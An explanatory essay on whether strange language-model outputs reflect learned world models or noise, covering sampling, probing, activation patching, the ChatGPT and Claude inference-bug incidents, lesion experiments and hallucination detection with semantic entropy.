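# Do strange outputs from language models reveal a learned world model or only noise?

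## How a language model produces text, and what an odd output could be evidence of

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that engineers train on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Most of their output reads like the work of a competent writer, but occasionally it is bizarre. A chatbot might confidently define a meaningless string of characters, repeatedly try to print an emoji that does not exist, or give driving directions that include a nonexistent street. Here, an *anomaly* is an output that a competent reader would not expect from the prompt and the model's usual performance.

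Researchers disagree about what strange outputs are evidence of. Some treat them as clues to how, or how badly, a model represents the world. Others attribute them to random sampling, gaps in the training data, or shortcuts that fail on unusual inputs. Examining the outputs more closely rarely settles the question, because the same strange sentence can result from chance, from structure in the system or its training that has nothing to do with the world the text describes, or from structure that does represent that world.

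### From tokens to a sampled word

A language model operates on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into these tokens. The pieces are common strings of letters and need not mean anything. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4's tokenizer, which cuts "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". GPT-3's tokenizer kept the number 940 whole but cut 941 into 9 and 41.

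Each token has an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents it inside the model. Training adjusts these lists until tokens that occur in similar contexts have similar numbers. The embedding is the starting value of the *residual stream*, a list of numbers that the model keeps for each position in the text. Each of the model's layers in turn adds its result to the stream. Within a layer, an attention component moves information between the streams of different tokens, and a feedforward component works on one token at a time (Rose-Hulman lecture slides, 2025). Through attention, the stream at the word "it" can receive information about the noun that "it" refers to. All the numbers that the model computes along the way are its *activations*.

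After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into one score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the *logits*. A standard formula turns them into probabilities, with a setting called *temperature*, $T$, that controls how evenly the probability spreads:

$$P(w) = \frac{e^{z(w)/T}}{\sum_{w'} e^{z(w')/T}}$$

Here $z(w)$ is the logit of token $w$. If a vocabulary has only three tokens, with logits 5, 3 and 1, their exponentials at temperature 1 are about 148.4, 20.1 and 2.7. These add up to 171.2, so the tokens get about 87%, 12% and 2% of the probability. At temperature 2 the formula halves the logits to 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5, and the probabilities become about 67%, 24% and 9%. Raising the temperature doesn't change the ranking of the tokens or anything inside the model, but the least likely token now comes up about once in 11 draws instead of once in 63.

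To generate text, the software picks a token at random, weighted by the model's probabilities, then adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this loop with the words "So long and thanks for". The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 as the next token. After "all" is added, it gives "the" a probability of 0.77.

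Sampling would occasionally lead even an excellent model with an accurate picture of the world to produce nonsense. Real vocabularies are large, and the many unsuitable tokens together hold some probability, so a draw from the full distribution will sometimes land on one of them. A slide from a University of Washington course on artificial intelligence (2026) gives the example of the opening "The city of Paris is", which unrestricted sampling continues with "accordion Tuesday gravel". Many systems therefore exclude the least probable tokens before they draw. *Greedy decoding* always takes the most probable token, so chance plays no part in the choice. The model also conditions on its own earlier output, so one unlucky draw becomes part of the text that every later token has to continue, and a whole paragraph of nonsense can follow.

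### What a world model would be

*When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) points out that "world model" has no precise agreed definition. People who argue over whether a network has one often have different properties in mind. To reduce this confusion, *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes a definition that experimenters can test.

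They illustrate the definition with a robot vacuum cleaner. There is a world $W$ (the living room) and an observation function $\alpha$ (the camera) that turns the world into input. The first half of the network, $f_1$, turns the input into activations. The second half turns the activations into an output, here commands to the motors. A world model $M$ is a simplified picture of the world, such as the robot's position on a floor plan. The activations contain that picture if some simple function $g$ can recover it from them:

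$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi(w) \quad \text{for every state } w \text{ of the world}$$

The right-hand side, $\varphi(w)$, is the robot's position as a person looking at the room would mark it on the plan. The left-hand side is what $g$ decodes from the network's activations after the network processes camera footage of the room. If the two agree, the activations encode the robot's position.

The function $g$ must be simple because a complicated enough $g$ could work out the robot's position by itself, and its success would then not be evidence that the network had done so. Researchers usually require $g$ to be linear, a weighted sum of activations. They find it by training a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a property of the world from a model's activations. If a probe succeeds, the model has a world model in the *weak sense*, meaning that the state of the world can be read from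 its activations.

Li and colleagues add conditions that exclude trivial cases. They call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function can recover the same state directly from the input. This condition is stricter than it seems, because counts of which words occur near which others already contain a rough linear picture of many facts, including geography. So a probe that finds the coordinates of cities in a language model's activations has not yet shown that the model worked anything out. They also call a world model "emergent" only if it is not simply what the network's task requires it to output. A network whose task is to label the mood of a review, for example, will obviously contain the mood of the review.

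None of this shows that the model uses the picture. Suppose one half of the activations contains a perfect floor plan, but the output depends only on the other half. A probe would find the floor plan, but it wouldn't help explain where the robot goes. To test for *causal use* of a representation, researchers change the activations and see how the output changes. Li and colleagues cite a network that Radford and co-workers trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One neuron in it tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. When the researchers fixed that neuron at zero, the network wrote negative reviews, and when they fixed it at one, it wrote positive ones. This supports a causal claim only about tone, because the neuron determines the tone but leaves the choice of the next character mostly open.

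A world model in the *strong sense* must be coherent, which means it must treat situations that are the same in the world the same way. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines this precisely for worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, such as board games or street maps. If two histories lead to the same state, a coherent model must allow exactly the same continuations after both. If they lead to different states, the model must allow at least one continuation after one history that it rules out after the other.

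The simpler test of counting how often a model's next move is legal can give a near-perfect score to a program that represents nothing about the game. Vafa and colleagues show this with a variant of Connect Four in which players fill a grid of seven columns and a thousand rows. Any column that still has room is a legal move, so a program that ignores the game and picks a column at random will be right in more than 99% of positions.

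A language model can also score perfectly on a task but poorly on coherence. Vafa and colleagues gave several models puzzles about how three people are seated. GPT-4, a leading model at the time, solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the seating completely. To test coherence, the researchers then gave it pairs of different clue sets that left the same seatings possible, and checked whether it accepted the same further clues after both. It scored 0.21 out of 1. Newer models may well do better.

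*Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), distinguishes the weak and strong senses in much the same way, but makes causal use part of the strong one. It is useful to keep causal use separate because a representation can steer the output and still be only one of several inconsistent fragments that do so. Li and colleagues mention such a mixture in a model trained on the board game Othello. The model has an internal board but also relies on *heuristics*, narrow rules that give the right answer in many cases without representing the whole situation. Li and colleagues suspect that many networks are like this. If they are right, the question of whether a network has a world model often has no yes-or-no answer, and it is better to ask which part of the mixture produced an anomaly.

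### Traces of structure, or noise?

A correct answer doesn't show how a language model produced it, since memory, a shortcut and a faithful representation would all give the same result. Anomalies are worth taking seriously because these three would lead to different errors, so a pattern in the wrong answers narrows down which of them the model is using.

*Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) uses a model's errors as evidence of what it represents. The model classified statements that go wrong for different reasons, and it often lumped the different kinds together as "paradox". The study proposes that the model represents a general disturbance, roughly "this resists an ordinary reading", more readily than the source of the disturbance. Evidence from the model's layers also supports this reading. Information about coherence was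 weak or absent in the embeddings, grew from layer to layer, and predicted the model's own verdict best in layers 17 and 18. The study does not claim that the model has a *concept* of impossibility, which seems appropriately cautious for one set of errors. That claim would require generalization to new systems of rules, robustness across domains and models, and proof that the structure plays a causal part in the judgment.

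Sceptics have three explanations to offer instead, and people tend to run them together under the name of noise.

*Sampling noise* is the variation that comes from drawing tokens at random. The anomalies it causes should differ from one attempt to the next and mostly vanish under greedy decoding.

A *distribution gap* is a difference between the inputs a model receives in use and those in its training data. Van Duijn and colleagues report an experiment by McCoy and co-workers in which GPT-4 decoded the same simple cipher correctly in 51% of cases when the solution was a probable English sentence and in 13% when it was an improbable one. Models that write out intermediate steps before they answer do much better, but their accuracy still varies with the probability of the solution. Another example is the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" often fails to produce "B is A".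 It does this without difficulty when the prompt supplies the facts, which suggests that the model can handle the symmetry and that the problem lies in how training stores a fact.

*Brittleness* means large changes in output after changes to the input that should not matter. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, give examples of models that answer a multiple-choice question correctly until someone shuffles the options, and models that can write a program when counting starts from zero but not when it starts from one. They also list a model that could reliably compute (9/5)x + 32 but not (7/5)x + 31. The first formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit and appears widely on the web, so the failure on the second can fairly be called either brittleness or a distribution gap.

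Of the three explanations, only sampling noise is noise in the statistical sense, meaning that it averages out over many samples. A brittle shortcut or a gap in the training data can produce the same wrong answer every time, so the error has structure, though not structure that represents the world. Anyone who calls an anomaly "just noise" should say which explanation they mean, because an experiment that rules out sampling noise does not rule out the other two.

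Millière and Buckner propose to treat the unflattering explanation of a model's behaviour as the null hypothesis and see whether evidence can refute it. Their null hypothesis is that the model works like "Blockhead", a machine imagined by Ned Block in 1981 that holds a conversation by looking up answers its programmers stored in advance. They compare this approach to Morgan's Canon, a rule in animal psychology that favours simple mechanisms over sophisticated ones. Van Duijn and colleagues warn, however, that failure on one occasion does not prove that the underlying capacity is missing. A child may fail a test because she misunderstood the question, and a language model may fail one because of the answer format or the way the tokenizer cuts the text. A strange output is therefore also weak evidence against a world model until someone has checked for such causes.

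Ludwig and colleagues do not fit easily into either camp. They are economists who want to use language models as measuring instruments, for example to label thousands of congressional bills by topic. A model's mistakes might average out in a large sample if they were random noise around an accurate world model. Ludwig and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot assume this, because errors do not follow the pattern that human intuition expects. Nor do they accept that brittleness is superficial and a sound world model lies beneath it. They judge the evidence for general world models to be mixed at best, citing among other things a model trained on Manhattan taxi routes and another trained on planetary orbits. They recommend labeling a small sample by hand and using it to correct the model's labels. In their own applications, without such a sample, changing the model or the wording of the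 prompt was enough to change the size, sign and statistical significance of an estimate.

This claim is about what a researcher may assume, and it is narrower than saying that language models have no world models. The evidence for it comes partly from small networks that researchers trained from scratch on a single kind of sequence, and those are very different from a commercial chatbot. The paper also says that errors cannot be reliably predicted, which looks too strong, since the probability of the solution predicted them rather well in the cipher experiment. But the central point still holds. Calling an error noise is an empirical claim, and it needs the same support as saying that the error reveals something about the model.

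### Weighing one explanation against another

An odd output supports one explanation over another if it is more probable when the first is true than when the second is. Statisticians call these two probabilities *likelihoods*, and their ratio measures how much the output should shift someone's belief from one explanation towards the other.

Suppose a chatbot gives a particular wrong answer. If the answer is an accident of chance, the model spreads its probability over many answers and this one comes up 10% of the time. If a stable cause inside the model favours the answer, it comes up 80% of the time. A single occurrence favours the stable cause by 8 to 1, which is not much. Now ask the same question in ten fresh conversations, and suppose the answer appears in eight of them. With $k$ for the number of occurrences:

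$$\frac{P(k = 8 \mid \text{stable})}{P(k = 8 \mid \text{chance})} = \frac{45 \times 0.8^8 \times 0.2^2}{45 \times 0.1^8 \times 0.9^2} \approx \frac{0.30}{0.00000036} \approx 800{,}000$$

(The 45 is the number of ways to choose which eight of the ten conversations contain the answer, and it cancels out.) Even someone who first thought the stable cause was a thousand times less likely than chance should now favour it by about 800 to 1. Running ten prompts takes only a few minutes, so people rarely have a good reason to argue over a single screenshot.

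The calculation holds only if each conversation is fresh and the experimenter fixed the answer in advance. Once a model has given an answer, it conditions on that answer for the rest of the chat, so a repeat may be mere copying. If any of ten equally probable wrong answers would have seemed notable, the ratio drops by a factor of ten. Screenshots on social media badly violate the second condition, because people pick out the odd outputs to post after seeing them. If ten thousand people send the same prompt, an output with a probability of one in a thousand will turn up about ten times.

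Even if all the conditions hold, the ratio of 800,000 to 1 only rules out sampling noise. It shows that the model puts most of its probability on that answer, but not why. A false picture of the world might produce the answer 80% of the time, but so might a brittle shortcut or a faulty tokenizer that cuts a name into misleading pieces. If all three would, the likelihood ratio between any two of them is 1, and even a million more samples wouldn't help distinguish them.

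We can test these possible causes of an odd output by rewording the prompt and asking related questions. If the tokenizer is at fault, the error should depend on spelling, and it may disappear when the user types the word with spaces between the letters. If the model is relying on a brittle shortcut, the error should come and go with changes of wording that don't affect the meaning. If the model has a false but coherent picture of the world, it should make the same mistake under every paraphrase and matching mistakes on related questions.

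### The tests

*Resampling*, the procedure in the example above, estimates how probable an anomaly is. *Greedy decoding*, in which the software always takes the most probable token, is a quicker test. If the anomaly still appears, random sampling did not cause it. Its disappearance is weaker evidence that it was only chance. For example, if a correct answer has a 50% probability and a wrong one has a steady 40%, the wrong answer will never appear under greedy decoding, even though something in the model keeps it at 40%.

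Greedy decoding on a public server can produce different texts from the same prompt. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He describes running one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman a thousand times at temperature zero on the open model Qwen3-235B. The runs produced 80 different texts. The first 102 tokens were the same in every run, but then 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Server load caused the differences. Servers process several users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order gives a slightly different sum, which occasionally changes which token ranks highest. After the engineers rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer mattered, all thousand texts were identical.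 Small variations at temperature zero therefore come from the server and are not evidence of what the model knows.

A *baseline with artificial errors* tests the idea that a model has the right picture of its world and makes only occasional mistakes. The experimenter randomly corrupts correct sequences at the model's own error rate, then compares them with the model's output. If the two look alike, the result is consistent with the idea. If the model's errors damage the overall picture more than the random errors do, the result counts against it. Vafa and colleagues used this baseline on their taxi model. The method needs a world with known rules, which is one reason so much of the research deals with games and maps.

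All of these tests examine only the model's inputs and outputs. Van Duijn and colleagues call this the behavioural level of evidence. They distinguish it from the representational level, which concerns what information the activations encode, and the mechanistic level, which concerns whether the model uses that information. They judge that the mechanistic level gives the strongest evidence and has the fewest studies. It requires access to a model's internal numbers, so most of the work covers small models and narrow tasks.

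Evidence about a model's internal representations comes from *probes with controls*. A probe trained on thousands of activations may learn the task by itself, so a high score needs a baseline. One control, which Li and colleagues take from earlier work by Hewitt and Liang, replaces the trained part of the network with a random function and trains the probe again. If the probe can still recover the state of the world, the information was already available in the input. If it can't, the trained network has probably done some of the computation needed to recover that state.

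*Causal intervention* gives evidence at the mechanistic level. In a common form, activation patching, a researcher runs the model on two inputs, one that leads to the target output and one that does not. Van Duijn and colleagues use "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", with "Paris" as the target. The researcher then repeats the Colosseum run with one component's activation copied over from the Eiffel Tower run. The effect of the patch is the share of the lost probability that it restores:

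$$\text{Effect} = \frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{Colosseum}}}{P_{\text{Eiffel}} - P_{\text{Colosseum}}}$$

If "Paris" has a probability of 0.9 in the Eiffel Tower run and 0.1 in the Colosseum run, and the patch raises it from 0.1 to 0.7, the effect is (0.7 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1), or 0.75. A value near 1 means this one component is enough to carry the information. A value near 0 is harder to interpret because every layer can read from the residual stream and write to it, so the same information may be in several places. Li and colleagues note that an effective intervention may have to change several layers at once.

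*Tracing the training data* means checking whether the model saw the text during training. Companies seldom publish their training data, so researchers often have to test for this indirectly. Ludwig and colleagues gave GPT-4o the first half of the descriptions of 10,000 congressional bills and asked for the rest. It completed 344 of them exactly, which is hard to explain unless those descriptions were in the training data. When told to ignore everything after the date the bill was introduced, it still completed 330 exactly. An exact match is strong evidence that the model saw the text, but a failed match doesn't rule it out, because a model can also benefit from text it can't recite.

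## Gibberish caused by faults in the software that runs the model

A trained language model is a file of fixed numbers called *weights*. During *inference*, a company's servers use these weights to compute answers, usually on several chips and for many users at once. A fault in the inference software can make a sound model produce gibberish, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly explained how this happened to their models.

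### ChatGPT in February 2024

On 20 February 2024, a user asked ChatGPT what a computer is and got a paragraph about "a web of art for the country, a mouse of science". Griffin (2024), in *ChatGPT has meltdown and starts sending alarming messages to users*, reported a recipe with the instruction "Forsake the new fruition morsel in your beloved cookery". Other answers drifted into Spanish, Latin or invented words. The problem seemed to affect GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and Digital Trends noted that some people could use ChatGPT normally.

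Many users soon asked whether ChatGPT was having a stroke. Others suggested that the AI had "gone rogue", according to The Daily Dot's *‘Reading this at 2am is scary’*. Griffin mentions a more technical guess, that the temperature was too high. The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *ChatGPT has gone berserk*, refused to speculate about the cause, but took the episode as a warning that such systems had never been stable. The most useful observation came from Jerry Packard, who commented on *ChatGPT having a stroke?* (2024), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log. He compared the output to Wernicke's aphasia, a disorder in which brain damage leaves speech fluent but largely meaningless, and pointed out that the syntax was mostly intact.

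OpenAI's incident log, *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), shows that engineers identified the problem seven minutes after they announced an investigation. ChatGPT was back to normal about seven and a half hours later. An update had introduced a bug in the step where the model chooses the numbers that stand for tokens, and it chose "slightly wrong numbers". The *inference kernels*, small programs that do the arithmetic on graphics chips (GPUs), had produced incorrect results in certain GPU configurations.

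This explanation is so short that it is ambiguous. The LessWrong post *Can someone explain to me what went wrong with ChatGPT* raised the possibility that the software had looked up the wrong words. Every token has an identifying number, and tokens with neighbouring numbers may have nothing in common, so a faulty lookup should have mixed up nouns, commas and word fragments indiscriminately. But the sentences had articles before nouns and prepositions in plausible places, which wrong probabilities explain much better.

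### Why the grammar survives

Suppose a model has written "A computer is a" and gives a logit of 24 to "machine", 16 to each of 200 other nouns, and 0 to each of 20,000 tokens that would break the grammar. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is realistic, because many different nouns follow "is a" in ordinary text and a verb almost never does. Now suppose a fault halves every logit. A commenter on Language Log mentioned a theory roughly like this, in which the code divided by the wrong number after the number of GPUs changed. The table gives the probabilities, and those for a different fault in which the software loses the top token.

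| Next token | Correct software | Logits halved | Top token lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| "machine" | 93.7% | 20.9% | 0% |
| One of the 200 other nouns | 6.3% | 76.5% | 99.999% |
| One of the 20,000 ungrammatical tokens | 0.00007% | 2.6% | 0.001% |

With halved logits, the model usually picks a wrong noun but breaks the grammar only about once in 40 tokens. Each wrong noun becomes part of the context for later tokens, so an answer can start well and get steadily worse. Even if these errors didn't affect later tokens, the model would get five such nouns right in a row only 0.04% of the time.

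Halving the logits is equivalent to sampling at temperature 2, so the guess about temperature was sensible. OpenAI's account doesn't show whether its error took this form, but random errors would have a similar effect. If each logit were off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 3, the largest gain among the 200 nouns would typically be about 8, enough to match "machine". The largest gain among the 20,000 ungrammatical tokens would be about 12, which would still leave that token 12 below "machine".

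So the fault was noise, but it acted on probabilities that the model had learned, and the output still reflects some of that learning. The output stayed grammatical because the model gives grammatical continuations much higher probability. "Web" and "mouse" are also obviously connected with computers, as one would expect if related nouns had higher logits than unrelated ones. But it would be a mistake to read "a mouse of science" as the model's idea of a computer.

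### Claude in August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces poor answers from the company's model Claude to three overlapping bugs. Users began to complain in early August 2025, but the company could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback.

The earliest fault, which was unrelated to gibberish, began on 5 August, when a routing error started sending 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for very long inputs. A routine change in load balancing on 29 August increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. The routing was "sticky", so users who had been sent to a wrong server tended to stay there. Some people got one degraded answer after another while others noticed nothing.

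The stray characters came from a misconfiguration that Anthropic deployed on 25 August to its servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips. The error occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should almost never appear in the context. Someone who asked a question in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and code might contain an obvious syntax error. In the example above, it is as if the score of one of the 20,000 ungrammatical tokens had jumped from 0 to 30. The software draws that token, but the scores are correct again at the next step. Nearly all of the text so far is English, so the answer continues in English. Anthropic notes that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, which is partly why the company's standard tests missed the problem.

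The last bug could remove the right token. Claude's software samples only from the top tokens that together reach a probability threshold, typically 99% or 99.9%. To find them, it has to rank tokens whose probabilities are spread over many chips. In December 2024, engineers discovered that the most probable token sometimes went missing at temperature zero. The model computed its probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the code into instructions for the chip, had moved some operations to the more precise 32-bit format. For example, 0.4012 becomes about 0.4004 in the 16-bit format. If one operation computes a maximum of 0.4012 and another searches the rounded values for a token that reaches it, it finds none.

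Anthropic added a workaround, then replaced it in late August 2025 with what it believed was a proper fix. This exposed another bug that the workaround had been hiding. A fast, approximate method for finding the top tokens was supposed to be inaccurate only about the least probable ones, but it returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Its behaviour also changed depending on whether debugging tools were on. The last column of the table shows that losing a top token can make a wrong noun almost certain while leaving the grammar flawless. Where only one token is right, such as a closing bracket in code, the same fault would cause a syntax error.

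Greedy decoding can't choose a token that the software has lost, so an anomaly that persists under greedy decoding may still come from a software fault.

### How the engineers could tell

The stray characters in Claude's output appeared on Anthropic's own TPU servers but not on the third-party platforms that offer the same models. If the weights had been responsible, the characters should have appeared on both. They began with the deployment of 25 August, and the last of them, in Sonnet 4, stopped on 2 September, the day engineers rolled the change back. Such a rollback restores the earlier configuration without changing the weights.

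Anthropic had code that reproduced the ranking bug on TPUs and gave correct results on ordinary processors. This strongly supports the diagnosis for Claude Haiku 3.5, where engineers had confirmed the bug. They never reproduced it on Sonnet 4 and removed the suspect code there only as a precaution, so the diagnosis for that model is a suspicion.

There is less public evidence about ChatGPT. The abrupt start and end would also fit a wrong temperature setting that somebody later corrected. Only the remark about GPU configurations points specifically to the kernels, and it rests on OpenAI's word. This hardly matters for interpreting the gibberish, though, since a wrong setting would also be a fault in how OpenAI ran the model. Marcus had a point that such systems are hard to debug (Anthropic needed weeks), but this engineering problem has little bearing on what the model represents.

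### Rounding and greedy decoding

Inference software can also change an answer when it has no bug. The server that gave 80 different texts about Richard Feynman at temperature zero was working as designed.

The texts differed because rounding errors depend on the order of additions. In an extreme case, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Thinking Machines multiplied the same two large matrices a thousand times on a GPU, and the results were identical to the last bit. This is evidence against the popular explanation that a chip's many cores finish, and therefore add numbers, in an unpredictable order.

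The number of requests that the server processes together varies. When there are many, each core can add up the numbers for one request from beginning to end. When there are few, some cores would be idle, so the software may split a long sum among several cores and then combine the partial sums. The same batch of requests always gives the same results, but a user can't know who else is using the server. Servers with TPUs or ordinary processors have this problem too.

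Such errors are normally tiny and matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. In the 16-bit format that Claude's software uses, numbers between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart, so tokens with logits of 15.01 and 15.02 could easily swap places, but a token that leads by 8 would stay ahead. The thousand Feynman texts first diverged over two acceptable names for his birthplace, then kept diverging until the most common version appeared only 78 times. Ordinary rounding can explain this kind of variation, but not a Thai greeting in an English sentence.

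Fixing the order of the additions prevents the variation but makes the model run more slowly. In a test by Thinking Machines, a thousand requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang's developers built the method into their open-source program for running models. Researchers studying an anomaly in an open model can now remove this source of variation first.

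### Deliberate damage to a model

The models' weights were undamaged in the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. In other work, researchers have damaged models on purpose and studied the resulting errors, much as neurologists study patients with brain injuries. If the errors depend on which part is damaged, they may reveal something about how the model works.

In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) set a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the weights in one component of one layer to zero. They repeated this throughout five small models, generated text mostly with greedy decoding, and used another language model to check 112,426 outputs for symptoms of aphasia. Damage to feedforward components led to vague, formulaic and off-topic text more often than damage to attention did. Early layers mattered more for grammar and meaning, and late-middle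 layers more for fluency. Symptom profiles were similar across three model families and different random choices of weights, so the errors do follow a pattern, though a modest one. The mixture of symptoms was largely unlike that of human patients.

*Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) reports a closer match, in which particular kinds of damage to a picture-naming model reproduced the complete error profiles of individual stroke survivors. The main exception was that the model substituted similar-sounding words much less often than the patients who mostly made that error. A match is probably easier to find here than in free text, because picture naming allows only a few kinds of error.

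*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) tried to produce specific types of aphasia in 11 models as they told the story of Cinderella or explained how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. The researchers trained a classifier on transcripts of people with and without aphasia, plus 259 "model scrambles", which are machine failures such as loops and stray brackets. They then disabled *attention heads*, the units that work in parallel within an attention layer, one at a time and ranked them by how much the output resembled the target type. Following this ranking, they disabled more and more heads together until the classifier gave that type a probability above 50%. Finally, they restored any heads that did not need to be disabled.

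This worked in 54 of 66 combinations of model, task and target, and the other 12 produced scrambled output. After losing 101 attention heads, Llama-2-13B-chat told the story of Cinderella as "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me." The classifier labeled this Broca's aphasia, in which patients speak in short, effortful fragments. The model still answered yes when asked whether it knew the story.

But the type of aphasia almost never carried over to other prompts. Lesions aimed at Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia produced the intended type in only 1 of 184 answers to prompts not used in the search. General damage did carry over: the lesioned models typically got 4 of 15 short language questions right, down from 8.5 before. The paper concludes that the breakdowns are structured deficits and not just random noise. For the lesions, that claims too much about the *type* of deficit. The search tried many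 lesions and kept those whose output on one prompt the classifier accepted, which is a form of cherry-picking. The classifier also accepted "You have to ask for it!", an ordinary sentence, as Broca's aphasia.

The paper has better evidence of structure from undamaged models. The researchers averaged a model's activations while it read aphasia patients' transcripts, subtracted the average for healthy speakers, and added the difference to the residual stream while the model wrote. On new prompts, the classifier found the intended type of aphasia in 67 of 153 answers, compared with 1 of 139 from lesioned versions of the same models. This suggests that the models represent something about how different kinds of impaired speech read. However, the directions for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia pointed largely the same way, so the two types were not cleanly separate.

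ChatGPT's gibberish in 2024 also resembled Wernicke's aphasia, apparently without any damage to the weights, so the resemblance alone doesn't show whether a model's weights are damaged. Repeating the prompt is more informative. The lesioned models gave the same answers word for word when the researchers regenerated them with greedy decoding. On Anthropic's faulty servers, the same prompt could work perfectly on one request and fail on the next.

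## Invented facts that change, and invented facts that repeat

A model can give a different wrong answer each time it is asked the same question, even when its servers are working properly. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods *hallucinations*.

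Other inventions appear in every attempt, some of them across models from several companies. Repetition alone can't establish that these recurring inventions reflect a false picture of the world, or that the birthdays are only noise.

### Why error-free training data still leads to errors

Models can copy the many mistakes in their training data, but Kalai and colleagues prove that a model would make errors even if every statement in that data were true. The proof concerns *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge amount of text.

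They start from an easier task, which is to judge whether a given statement is true. Any language model can do this after a fashion, if we accept the statements to which it gives more than a certain probability and reject the rest. Suppose half of the test statements are true and half are random errors. Then

$$\text{errors in generating} \;\geq\; 2 \times \text{errors in judging} \;-\; \frac{V}{E} \;-\; \delta$$

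Here $V$ is the number of acceptable answers to each question, $E$ is the number of wrong ones, and $\delta$ roughly measures how badly *calibrated* the model is. (When a well-calibrated model gives answers a probability of 70%, about 70% of them are right.) Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small.

A model can't work out a person's birthday from other facts about them. If the date is missing from the training data, the model learns that a date belongs in the answer but not which one, so it judges statements about the birthday no better than a coin flip, with an error rate of 1/2. There are 364 wrong dates and two acceptable answers, the right date and "I don't know". A perfectly calibrated model will therefore answer wrongly at least 1 − 2/364 of the time, or about 99.5%.

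Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's to estimate how many facts are missing. If 20 of the first 100 birds someone sees on an island are the only ones of their species seen so far, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Einstein's birthday appears so often that models seldom get it wrong.

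A model that always said "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would predict text terribly. Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance only when appropriate. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right then has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

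So the choice among the three dates was random, but training explains why the model gave a date at all. The theory is a worse fit for invented facts that repeat. A calibrated model should put nearly all its probability on an answer only when such answers are nearly always right, so a model that gives the same wrong date ten times out of ten is badly calibrated on that question. This can happen because training after pretraining may undo calibration. Some errors have nothing to do with missing facts. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. The related model R1 spells out the word before answering and gets it right.

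### Measuring how much the answers vary

In 2024 Sebastian Farquhar and co-workers published a way to detect the changing kind of error, called *semantic entropy*. The software samples several answers to the same question and sorts them into groups by meaning, with a second model that checks whether each of two answers implies the other. It then computes the entropy of the groups:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

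where $p_i$ is the share of the answers in group $i$. Suppose ten answers form groups of 7, 2 and 1. Then $H$ = 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.2 × 1.609 + 0.1 × 2.303, or about 0.80 nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Ten different answers give ln 10, about 2.30 nats, and ten identical answers give 0. The three birthdays give ln 3, about 1.10, the highest possible value for three samples.

Samples are sorted by meaning because a model may phrase one correct answer in many ways, and *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) points out that a token-based measure would count these variations as uncertainty. Long texts are harder to sort, since two biographies may agree on the birthplace but differ on the career, so *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) tests one claim at a time. It takes 25 samples, sorts them by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither, and computes the entropy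 across the three groups.

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the method finds only a subset of hallucinations. These are *confabulations*, arbitrary wrong answers that change from one sample to the next. High entropy doesn't show why the answers vary, and answers with low entropy can still be wrong.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied wrong answers that a model repeats. For each question they took one answer by greedy decoding and 15 random samples. They called an error *self-consistent* if all 16 answers were wrong and meant the same thing. They scored detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random wrong answer a higher error score than a random right one, so 0.5 is chance. Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied, but between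 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones.

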